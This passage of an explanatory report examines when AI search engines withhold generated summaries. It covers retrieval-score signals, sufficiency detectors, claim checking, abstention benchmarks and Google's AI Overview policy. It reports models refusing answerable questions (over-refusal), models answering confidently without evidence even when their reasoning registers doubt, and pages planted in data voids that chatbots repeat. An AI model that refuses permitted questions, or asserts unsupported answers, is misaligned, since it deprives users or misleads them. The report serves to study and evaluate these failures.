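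The researchers got better results from the spread of the scores than from the top score alone. Suppose the best page scores 0.85 for two different queries. If the 25th page scores 0.60 for one query, that suggests the best page stands out. If it scores 0.83 for the other, that suggests the system found many vaguely related pages. On questions that required logical reasoning, the top score alone had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.57 with the main neural systems. Measures of spread raised this to between 0.59 and 0.65.

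Holdcroft and colleagues then had a language model answer 1,384 of the reasoning questions from each system's top five pages. It was right 63.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.8% when it answered only the half of the questions with the largest gaps between the first and 25th scores, and to 74.1% when it answered only the top tenth. Selecting the same fractions by the top score instead gave 64.5% and 65.8%. The gap is the better signal, but a system that used it to withhold nine answers in ten would still get about a quarter of the remaining ones wrong.

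The gap could also be misleading on the open web. Benchmarks often mark only a few pages as relevant to each question, but a popular search may have hundreds of good pages with almost equal scores, in which case a small gap would be a good sign.

Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, combined several of these signals to predict whether a search had missed a page needed to answer the question. The questions were multi-hop, meaning they needed facts from more than one page, as when one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. The inputs included the top score, its lead over the second score, its margin over the average of the top 50, and the number of words in the question. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, used these to estimate the probability that the top five results contained every page needed. The calculation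 takes less than a millisecond once the search scores are available.

The search missed at least one needed page for 39.5% of the 514 test questions. That rate was 24.9% among the 70% of questions with the highest predicted chance of success, and 20.6% among the top half. These figures measure only retrieval. A model might still answer correctly from memory when a page is missing, or answer incorrectly when it has every page.

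In that test a language model had helped to choose the pages. With plain similarity search, 62.1% of searches on the same benchmark failed. The predictor still improved on random withholding by 19 percentage points, averaged over all levels of coverage, compared with 21 before. But on average only 55.6% of the searches it kept were complete, so a good predictor does not make up for a poor search.

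Bacellar also tested how to choose the threshold. The obvious method is to take about 500 questions and pick the lowest threshold that meets the target failure rate on them. In repeated trials, thresholds chosen this way missed the target on new questions 56% to 67% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, which allows for chance variation in the sample, missed it only 4% to 7% of the time, but the system answered fewer questions. When the target was a 20% failure rate, in 60% of trials the procedure could not certify any threshold, so the system answered nothing.

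After a low score, the search engine can search again instead of showing only links. In Bacellar's test, a second pass that used more resources recovered 27 of the 203 failed searches.

None of these scores indicates whether a page is true, so a search engine also needs some measure of source quality. Google once used one publicly, putting a warning banner at the top of the page when its systems lacked high confidence in the overall quality of the results for a query. A company would need a similar test to withhold a summary when it finds a data void.

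For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected Google's results for 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, running every query in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The low-quality banner appeared on 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The average reliability rating of the websites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 out of 1 over that time, so better results do not explain why the banner disappeared.

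The banner appeared inconsistently while it was in use. In June 2024, about every four hours, the researchers repeated 301 queries that had received it in the first round. On average, 3.2% of the queries that showed the banner in one run did not show it in the next. The banner also never appeared on queries that restricted the results to one website, even when that website had a reliability rating of zero.

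Robertson and colleagues trained models to predict which queries had the banner. A model that read only the query found 57% of them, while one that also used the results found 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Data voids are thus easier to recognize from the query and results together than from the query alone. This makes sense because a phrase can be harmless one week and attract many bad pages the next.

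The better model flagged 29 to 58 times as many data voids as Google had. Google may have been very cautious, but some of the difference could be the model's error, since it learned from Google's erratic banner. The website ratings don't show how much of the difference is error. In the first round, only 17.9% of the pages with a banner had an average rating below 0.5, and only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million results pages contained a rated website other than social media. Ratings are presumably scarcest for obscure subjects.

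Agreement between sources is another possible signal, but it means little unless the sources are independent. Five pages may agree only because they all copied the same press release. AI-written pages make independence harder to judge, because many of them may repeat one model's mistake. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16% of the sources that generative search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated.

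In a data void, there may be no other sources to compare. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that pages planted in data voids surfaced in chatbots' responses 31% of the time, and that only 26.8% of the planted content the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. Requiring two independent sources would block many of these answers, but it would also block answers based on the county's water test at Lake Orrin, because only the county tests the water there. A better rule would make an exception for bodies that are the natural authority on a fact, though someone would have to decide which bodies qualify.

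### Whether the text contains an answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Duke University and Google developed the idea of sufficient context in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Retrieved text gives sufficient context for a query if it supports at least one plausible answer. It is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Applying the definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a search engine can use it on live queries.

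The paper's examples show how strict its definition of sufficient context is. A text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Context can also be sufficient for an ambiguous query. For "What sport does Mia play?", a text is sufficient if it describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, because it distinguishes the two and answers the question for each.

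To automate the judgment, Joren and colleagues first labelled 115 pairs of queries and texts by hand. They chose hard cases, where the text often mentioned the right people and places without answering the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, though with only 115 pairs its true accuracy could plausibly be from 87% to 96%. A cheaper model reached 87.8%. Checking whether the text contained the known right answer reached 80.9%, but a search engine couldn't use this method because it doesn't have the right answer in advance.

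The researchers then used the automatic rater to study how language models behave. With retrieved text, the models answered more questions correctly but abstained less, although the researchers had expected the text to turn false answers into correct ones or into abstentions. Without retrieved text, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 84.1%. With it, the figures fell to 18.6% and 52%. GPT-4o's abstention rate changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient, and they also made mistakes when it was sufficient.

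The leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from training, and some combined a fact in the text with one the model had learned. Others were guesses, which are right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

Joren and colleagues therefore considered it heavy-handed to withhold every answer that lacks sufficient context. For a search engine, this simple rule looks more reasonable. If the links are worth 0.6 and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, an answer needs an 80% chance of being right, and even 62% falls well short. If the links are worth only 0.1, the threshold drops to 55% and some of these answers should appear. However, when the model recalls an answer from training, the reader has no source page to check.

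The proposed method combines the sufficiency label from the cheaper rater with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A logistic regression fitted to past errors weights the two signals, and the system withholds answers whose combined score is below a threshold. Only the sufficiency label is available before generation, because the model has to write an answer before it can rate it.

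Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, the gain was over 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions. The label added nothing for Google's smaller Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, a harder benchmark. Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right overall, and its confidence already identified most of the detectable errors. Models trained to answer "I don't know" still gave false answers more often than they abstained.

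The definition deliberately allows text to be sufficient even if it is false. In 2024, for example, an AI Overview repeated advice to eat rocks from a satirical article, which contained a plausible answer to a question about how many rocks to eat. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a worst-case test of this problem. For 500 questions about common misconceptions, the researchers supplied the misconception itself as the retrieved text, and a standard system answered only 15% of the questions correctly. Real searches rarely return nothing but a misconception, so the figure measures how much models can depend on their sources rather than how often they would be wrong in use.

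Later sufficiency judges have made different trade-offs. The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026), which decides whether a system should keep searching, rarely accepted inadequate evidence on HotpotQA, with a false-positive rate of 6.44%, but it rejected 31.6% of the cases where the evidence was adequate. That balance is reasonable if a rejection leads to another search, but the lost answers matter more if a rejection removes the summary.

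Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested whether telling the language model to abstain could replace a separate judge. They instructed 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence. All 12 were fairly small open models, and leading models may follow the instruction better, but even the best of them would need a check.

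Chen and colleagues also found that some tests of sufficiency are much too easy. When the insufficient examples pair a passage with an unrelated question, a program that counts shared words scores 0.993. The score is the share of pairs in which the program ranks the sufficient example above the insufficient one, so 0.5 is chance. On SQuAD 2.0's handwritten questions, the same program scored 0.573. In another dataset, a program using only the number of passages scored 0.891. A company that tests its detector on random mismatches could easily and wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

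Their own detector, RINSE, checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. RINSE averaged 0.837 on six datasets after the researchers reduced the shortcuts, while a leading model using Joren and colleagues' instructions scored 0.784. The comparison somewhat favors RINSE because the leading model gave only yes-or-no labels, which often tied, and each tie counted as half a point.

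One dataset contains invented news stories, which a model cannot have memorized. On these stories, the four methods that judged a model's draft answer scored 0.503 to 0.520, little better than chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. This favours checking the evidence first when a search is about breaking news, because the model has not memorized those events either and may answer as confidently as it does about events it has memorized.

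The practical benefit was smaller than one would expect from these scores. When Chen and colleagues put RINSE in front of the 12 models, the share of questions that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1% for insufficient questions and from 86.1% to 78.3% for sufficient ones. RINSE therefore stopped about one in five answers to insufficient questions and one in eleven answers to sufficient ones. A stricter threshold would stop more of both.

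### A critic trained on misleading questions

Relevance and sufficiency checks don't test whether the query itself contains a mistake. Liu and colleagues built a detector for queries that cause a search to retrieve bad evidence. The detector, which they call an evidence critic, estimates whether a page would lead a language model to the right answer even if the user is mistaken about something.

To train the critic, the researchers took questions with known answers and had a language model write five misleading versions of each. A question about who painted the Mona Lisa, for instance, might assume that Michelangelo did. Another model then answered every version using one page at a time. If a page led to the right answer in four of the five versions, it scored 0.8. The critic learned to predict this score from the query and the page, so it doesn't need the five versions when in use. It filters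 out pages that score below a threshold, and if no page passes, the system withholds the answer.

The main test had 3,610 misleading questions. When the system answered all of them, it got 52.6% right. When it skipped the 20% with the weakest evidence, it got 62% of the rest right, and when it answered only the half with the strongest evidence, it got 78% of those right. The table shows these results per 100 questions.

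| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 80 | 49.6 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 13.6 |

Dropping the first 20 questions prevents about 17 wrong answers and loses about 3 right ones, which is clearly worthwhile. Dropping the next 30 prevents about 19 wrong answers and loses about 11 right ones, which is also worthwhile if the links are good, even at low stakes. But 22% of the remaining answers are still wrong, which is far too many for a health query.

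Ordinary relevance scores failed this test, because accuracy hardly rose as the system dropped the questions with the lowest scores. A relevance model gives high scores to pages that match the query, so when the query contains a false premise, a page can score high by repeating it. If someone asks how shark cartilage stops tumors, a page promoting it as a cure matches the wording better than a page reporting that it doesn't work. When the search had found at least one page with the right answer, the relevance model ranked such a page first 36.5% of the time, and the critic 48.3%.

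Much of the improvement came from training on the misleading questions. An ordinary relevance model led to 40.9% correct answers with no withholding. A similar model trained on the misleading questions reached 48%, and the critic's more elaborate training added the last 4.6 percentage points. A company could probably get more than half the benefit by adding misleading questions to its existing ranking model's training data.

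The critic may not do as well on mistakes it has not seen. Liu and colleagues trained and tested it on the same three types of misleading question: those with a false fact about a person or thing, a false belief about the subject, or an unrelated added sentence. When they left one of the first two types out of training, accuracy on that type fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which contains misconceptions that people really hold, 47% of answers were correct with the critic, compared with 35.5% with the ordinary relevance model. Asking GPT-4o to rank the pages was only half a point less accurate than using the critic, but it took about 20 seconds, while the critic took about a fifth of a second.

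### From benchmarks to live search

The comparisons between methods should transfer to a search engine better than the thresholds and error rates, which depend on the mix of queries, the search system and the model. Holdcroft and colleagues found that the spread of scores beat the top score in most of their tests, which covered many retrieval systems and several kinds of question. It would be surprising if a search engine's own scores showed the opposite, except on popular queries with many good pages. Several research groups, testing many models, have also found that models answer without enough evidence.

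Some signals that predict failure on benchmarks may not predict it in live search. On one of Bacellar's datasets, question length predicted failure as well as the full formula did, probably because longer questions there involved more linked facts. In live search, a longer query may be more specific and therefore easier to answer.

A question that a benchmark labels unanswerable may have an answer on the web. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examines 800 questions that two benchmarks list as unanswerable. Some were badly formed or had false premises, but others were labeled unanswerable only because the benchmark had failed to retrieve an article with the answer, which was available elsewhere on the web. A detector trained on such labels could learn to withhold answers that a search engine can find.

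The labels also go out of date. Pletenev and colleagues cite a benchmark question about the largest economy in Africa, where the recorded answer was Nigeria but the correct answer in 2025 was South Africa. A system that found the current answer would be marked wrong, and a detector trained on that result would learn to treat good evidence as unreliable.

Speed limits which checks a search engine can run on every query. RINSE usually takes 36.5 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of cases take over 600 milliseconds, which users might notice. A company could run the sub-millisecond score check on every query and the slower checks only on uncertain or high-stakes ones. It would need to test the checks together, since an error in the first could stop a query from reaching the slower ones.

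The most informative test would use a random sample of live queries, including those where the detector blocked an answer. Reviewers would judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient and true, and how well the links alone would have served the user. Outside researchers can't run this test because they lack the search engine's query logs and the text it retrieved for queries that got no answer.

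## Experiments on checking a drafted answer and on models that decline

The checks in the previous section run before the model writes anything, so they cannot catch mistakes the model makes while writing. Once a draft exists, software can compare it with the pages, have the model write it again, or ask the model how sure it is, then discard the draft if it fails the check.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

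Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, set out a full procedure for checking a draft against its sources, which starts by splitting the draft into claims. Suppose the draft reads "Lake Orrin is safe for swimming today. The county tested the water this morning." The search engine found the county's result for the north beach, the tourist board's page and the forum thread about green scum. The two claims and three passages make six pairs, and for each pair a small language model estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. The table gives invented probabilities in that order.

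| Claim | County result | Tourist board | Forum thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lake is safe today | 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.45 / 0.50 |
| The county tested this morning | 0.97 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.98 |

The next step combines the six results. The software records how many claims have a passage that mostly supports them (one of the two), the strongest support (0.97), the strongest refutation (0.45) and the average probability of "neither" (0.63). It also measures how uncertain the verdicts are and how much the passages conflict, and it can add the search system's own confidence in the passages. A logistic regression turns all this into probabilities for three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient. The final score is

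score = probability of "supported" − β × uncertainty

where β sets how much uncertainty counts. If the probability of "supported" is 0.55, the uncertainty is 0.40 and β is 0.5, the score is 0.35. The system shows the draft only if "supported" is the likeliest label and the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, it withholds this draft.

Simpler ways of combining the verdicts can fail here. Taking the strongest support gives 0.97, from the harmless claim about the test, so the draft passes. Averaging in passages unrelated to the claim obscures a single clear refutation.

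Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA, the multi-hop benchmark. Some examples had all the evidence the answer needed. In others, the researchers removed a necessary fact, replaced the evidence with passages on the same topic that lacked the necessary link, or supplied only irrelevant passages. In the rest, they kept the evidence but changed a name, number or date in the answer so that the evidence contradicted it.

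The main score, macro-F1, weights the three labels equally, and a perfect checker gets 1. SURE-RAG scored 0.91, compared with 0.65 for averaging the passages and 0.73 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. A model that read the question, the answer and all the passages together scored 0.89, so the separate steps added little accuracy. However, they let an engineer see which claim failed and which passage was responsible.

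A live system would probably score lower than 0.91, because the test included retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the examples. When they replaced these with scores from an ordinary keyword search, the result fell to 0.83. Removing the measures of disagreement, conflict and claim coverage one at a time made almost no difference.

As a gate, the method helped most at low coverage. When it answered only the 30% of examples with the highest scores, 16.4% of the answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. At 50% coverage the figures were 36.0% and 37.8%, and at 70% the advantage was gone. This is probably due to the mix of examples. The results imply that only about a third of the answers in the test were supported. If so, about 53% of the answers given at 70% coverage would lack support even with a perfect checker. A search engine whose drafts are mostly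 good would have more to gain at high coverage, but this test doesn't measure how much.

The ranking reversed on HaluBench, a set of longer, more natural answers that the researchers had not trained the method on. GPT-4o scored 0.74 at detecting bad answers there, and SURE-RAG scored 0.33. Search summaries look more like the HaluBench answers than like the short ones in the main test. The main test also used only single-claim answers, so it did not test the splitting step.

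### Finding the evidence and judging it

A checker has to find the passages that bear on a claim and then decide what they show. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that a system can be good at finding passages but bad at judging them.

The Conformal Evidence Sets method returns one set of passages that support a claim and another set that refute it. For example, one test claim said there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and went into the supporting set, while another gave 40,627 and went into the refuting set. The researchers chose the cut-offs for inclusion using conformal prediction on 2,000 claims whose evidence was known. When genuine supporting passages were available, they aimed to include at least one 90% of the time, and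 they set the same target for refuting passages. On 2,000 new claims, the method achieved 92.1% for supporting passages and 92.9% for refuting passages.

Jenkins and Cardei then replaced the model that scored the passages with a weaker one. The supporting set still included a genuine passage 87.7% of the time, because the method let in more passages, an average of 6.7 per claim instead of 3.3. But the accuracy of the verdicts fell from about 90% to 52%. Almost every claim in this comparison was supported, so the accuracy figure mainly reflects how often the checker recognized support.

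The researchers also tested a stricter rule, which gave a verdict only when one side led the other by a larger margin. This raised the better model's accuracy from 90.1% to 92.9% but lowered the weaker model's from 51.6% to 36.3%, because the weaker model's verdicts were less reliable when the margin was large. A company with a poor checker therefore cannot count on a higher threshold to make it safe.

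Verdicts are easier to assess on FEVER, a dataset with similar numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims. The method was right about 80% of the time. It gave a verdict on about 27% of the undecidable claims, and about 27% of its abstentions were on claims that had evidence.

The researchers also ran a small live test with 60 questions, a keyword search and a small language model, whose answers contained 194 claims. The search found a supporting passage for 18 claims, and the method included one for 17 of them. But 142 claims had no evidence either way, and the method did not abstain on any of them. Most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context rather than facts, so the exact result may not carry over to other systems. However, the method's low cut-off was also part of the cause. To include a supporting passage 90% of the time, the method had to accept any passage with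 about an 8% chance of supporting the claim. That suits a person who wants to inspect the evidence, but a check that withholds only when it finds no such passage will hardly ever withhold anything.

### Asking the model again

Another check, which needs no passages, is to ask the model the same question several times. A model that has learned a person's birthday will usually give the same date, while one that is guessing may give a different date each time.

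Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 using 4,326 factual questions. Each model wrote two answers to each question and then judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The check reduced the errors of all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct answers.

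Requiring two drafts to agree reduces both right and wrong answers, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, and its wrong answers almost never match each other. If the search engine shows an answer only when two drafts agree, the user gets a right answer 36% of the time, almost never gets a wrong one, and gets links the other 64%. If a right answer is worth 1, links 0.6 and a wrong answer −1, the value per query rises from 0.20 with a single draft to 0.74. But if the model's errors come from a common misconception, or from a bad page that it reads both times, the two drafts will agree and the user will see the wrong answer.

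A developer who counts only correct answers would therefore reject the check. But when Kalai and colleagues stated in the prompt a penalty for wrong answers and applied it in scoring, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

### Asking the model how sure it is

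The easiest check is to tell the model to abstain when its confidence is below a set level. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough to avoid negative scores. Small models may hardly respond to the instruction.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 1,000 short questions to 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, and their decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Frequent abstention is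 therefore not enough to show that a model is following the stated threshold.

Prompts also transfer badly between models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt used to make GPT-4o abstain below a stated confidence did not work on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases to find wording that worked.

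It is more dependable to have the model estimate its confidence and let separate software apply the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers. After using checked answers to correct the models' estimates, Moon found that this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon applied a correction from one set of questions to another, the method did worse than the line at 0.75.

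Separate software also helps when a model doesn't follow instructions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of 100 questions when told to, while an external gate made it abstain on all 100. But every question in that test called for abstention, so the test didn't measure how many good answers the gate would block.

### Self-questioning before an answer

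In what Şenol treats as the main version of a more elaborate method, the model lists the pieces of information that the question requires and rates its support for each. Software averages the ratings and abstains if the average is below a threshold. Otherwise the model writes an answer from the pieces that it rated highly enough. As noted earlier, thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 made little difference, but the method had more effect at 0.90.

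The table shows results per 100 questions for eleven models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and for five models on Natural Questions, which comes from real searches. The baseline is a prompt that asks the model to reason and then answer.

| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Ordinary reasoning | 86.9 | 13.1 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Self-questioning | 78.7 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
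| Natural Questions | Ordinary reasoning | 58.8 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | Self-questioning | 55.6 | 27.4 | 17.0 |

On TruthfulQA, about 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the ordinary prompt had answered correctly, and the other 31% would have been errors. If links are worth 0.6 and a wrong answer is worth −1, the system should show an answer only when the chance of error is at most 20%, so it was right to withhold this group. If links are worth only 0.1, the limit rises to 45%, and the system should have shown these answers.

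The trade-off was better on Natural Questions, where the method avoided about 14 wrong answers for every 3 right ones it lost. But at the same values, the remaining answers and the links together are worth 38 points per 100 questions, while showing only links would be worth 60. The models in this test had no access to search, which would presumably have helped them a lot. Self-questioning can improve a weak system without making its answers good enough to put above the links.

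### Whether models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark of abstention. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram, but not her weight, and asks how much to give her. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it. The benchmark counts both replies as abstention, so its definition of abstention is broader than withholding an answer.

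Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. In two comparisons, training a model to reason at length reduced its abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models internally register when a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. A prompt describing when to abstain improved the AbstentionBench results without causing many more wrong abstentions.

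The models in those studies are now old, and there is less evidence on whether the problem persists in newer ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested newer models on 6,069 instructions to robots, such as a request involving an object that isn't in the picture. As in the earlier studies, more reasoning effort reduced abstention across the GPT 5.4 family, and model size had little effect. But instructions to robots are quite different from search queries.

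*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is closer to search because the models had to answer from supplied text. The researchers took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the text, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. Some changes were minor enough that the model should still have answered. Where it should have refused, it had to give the right reason. The best model did so 73.0% of the time with one document, and the best result with several documents was only 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to refuse in just 4.3% of the cases that called for it, so it would have looked excellent on a test containing only unanswerable questions, but it wrongly refused over 60% of the answerable ones.

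Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, measured both kinds of mistake in recent models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows how often each model abstained.

| Model | Right answer available | Right answer removed |
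|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate rose by 11 points, but it would have risen by 37 if the model had detected every missing answer.

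Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake, because a right answer was available. That is too harsh for a search engine, since a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain. Their figures imply that, per 100 such questions, ChatGPT Astra got about 34 right and 3 wrong and abstained on 63, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol got about 58 right and 42 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and links shown in place of an abstention earn 0.6, Astra scores 69 and Sol about 15. If the links earn nothing, Astra still leads by 31 to 15. Astra had the most "false" abstentions but was the more useful model, at least on obscure questions without access to search. No Arctic expert reviewed the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

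Leading models have improved at balancing knowledge and caution. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when it launched the first version. On the current version, from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it does not know the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

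The same test reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind the leaders at 8%. A model that knows little can still get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, so a company shouldn't choose a model on this figure alone.

### What the checks miss and what they cost

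No check in this section reliably catches an error in the source itself. If the county's test was wrong, repeated drafts would still agree, and the source would still seem to justify high confidence in the answer.

A model that checks its own work may also repeat the mistake it made while writing. Muhamed and colleagues had four models alter test questions and then judge whether the alterations met the instructions. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own alterations and 82.1% of the others'. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite bias, and judging test questions differs from judging a summary, but the result is still a reason to use a different model as the checker. A different model gives only limited protection, since both models may have learned the same error from the same web pages.

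Every check takes time and computation. Checking each of ten claims against each of ten passages takes 100 comparisons, though many can run at once. Kalai and colleagues' method needs two drafts and a judgment, and self-questioning needs three or four model calls instead of the one needed for an ordinary answer. A search engine that checks the whole draft can't show it word by word as the model writes, so the user waits longer to see anything. For popular queries, the company could check an answer once and store it, but it would need to check again when the pages changed.

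Long summaries make over-withholding more likely. Suppose a checker passes 95% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. A summary with ten supported claims has a 60% chance of passing in full, so a rule that discards the draft after one failed claim would discard 40% of fully supported summaries. The rule would be right to discard many real drafts. If one claim in nine lacks support, as in the analysis that Petrova described, and unsupported claims occur independently, only about 31% of ten-claim summaries are fully supported. In practice unsupported claims probably cluster, so the share would be higher. Deleting the failed claim and showing the rest would save many of these summaries, though the software would have to check the shortened text again.

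## What search companies say about when they show a summary

Search companies could use any of these checks, but they publish little about which ones they run or how strictly they apply them. Google set out its policy for AI Overviews in the March 2025 document that introduced AI Mode.

### Google's two conditions

Google's policy is to show an AI Overview when it adds something beyond what people already get from Search and Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google gives the example of someone who wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources.

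Both conditions appear in the search rule from the theory section, where added benefit is b − v, the value of a right answer beyond the links, and confidence is p. In that rule, the confidence an answer needs depends on how much it would add and how much harm an error would do. Google doesn't say whether its own requirement changes with either, or what it means by confidence. It could mean a score for each draft, or that staff tested a type of query and liked the results.

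The document also covers several kinds of query on which a summary is riskier.

| Kind of query | Google's wording |
|---|---|
| Highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics | "with the goal of preventing AI Overviews from appearing" |
| Uncommon or nonsensical searches that lead to data voids | "improvements designed to limit AI Overviews from appearing" |
| Current events and breaking stories | "AI Overviews may not appear" |
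| "Your Money or Your Life" topics | "an even higher bar for showing supporting information" |

Sensitive topics are the only category where Google's stated aim is to block every summary. Google limited summaries for data voids after the widely shared errors of May 2024. For breaking news, it says summaries "may not appear", which is consistent with showing them at almost any frequency. High-stakes queries have a higher bar for sources. This should prevent some summaries, because sometimes no page will meet the bar, but Google doesn't say what happens then. The Lake Orrin query concerns health, has an answer that changes daily and has few good sources, and someone who had read the whole document still couldn't predict whether it would get a summary.

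Google publishes no confidence threshold, list of blocked topics or error target, and it doesn't promise to tell users when it has withheld an answer. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a detailed list of rules would help spammers and a raw confidence score of 0.9 would mean little to outsiders. But publishing an error target seems unlikely to help anyone cheat, and telling users when an answer was withheld would help them judge the links.

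Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires, describes a step that the March document leaves out. Before generating an AI Overview, the system runs the query through safety classifiers that check for requests for hate speech, sexually explicit content, violent content, or content about people who are not public figures. This check uses only the query, so it comes at the earliest of the three points where the system can stop. A match probably blocks the summary, though Google doesn't say so outright.

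In the same report, Google says it applies stricter policies to search features than to links because people may find a feature more credible due to how the page presents it, and because prominent placement emphasizes the content. These are good reasons to withhold a summary of material that Google would still allow as a link.

The report also gives the precision of the automated filters for Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Precision here means the share of blocked items that deserved blocking. It was over 99% for spam and between 73% and 90% for racy, commercial, violent and profane content. At 73%, about one blocked item in four was a mistake. Google gives no such figure for the classifiers that guard AI Overviews.

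### Changes in the help pages

A June 2026 version of Google's help page for users gives a simpler rule. AI Overviews appear when Google's systems determine that generative AI can be "especially helpful". The page doesn't mention the confidence condition or the sensitive topics. Google may still apply both, since help pages simplify, but people who read only this page wouldn't learn that a summary has to pass a quality test. The page also advises people to ask several versions of a question, which is a sensible way to compare answers but gives a doubtful answer more chances to pass the threshold.

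Google has dropped its age limit for AI Overviews. In December 2024 it offered them to users over 18 in a list of countries, but on its 2026 page it offers them to "all users" (schools have a separate rule). The age limit was one of the few rules for when a summary appears that outsiders could have tested. Common Sense Media considers Google's AI answers not safe enough to be children's default source.

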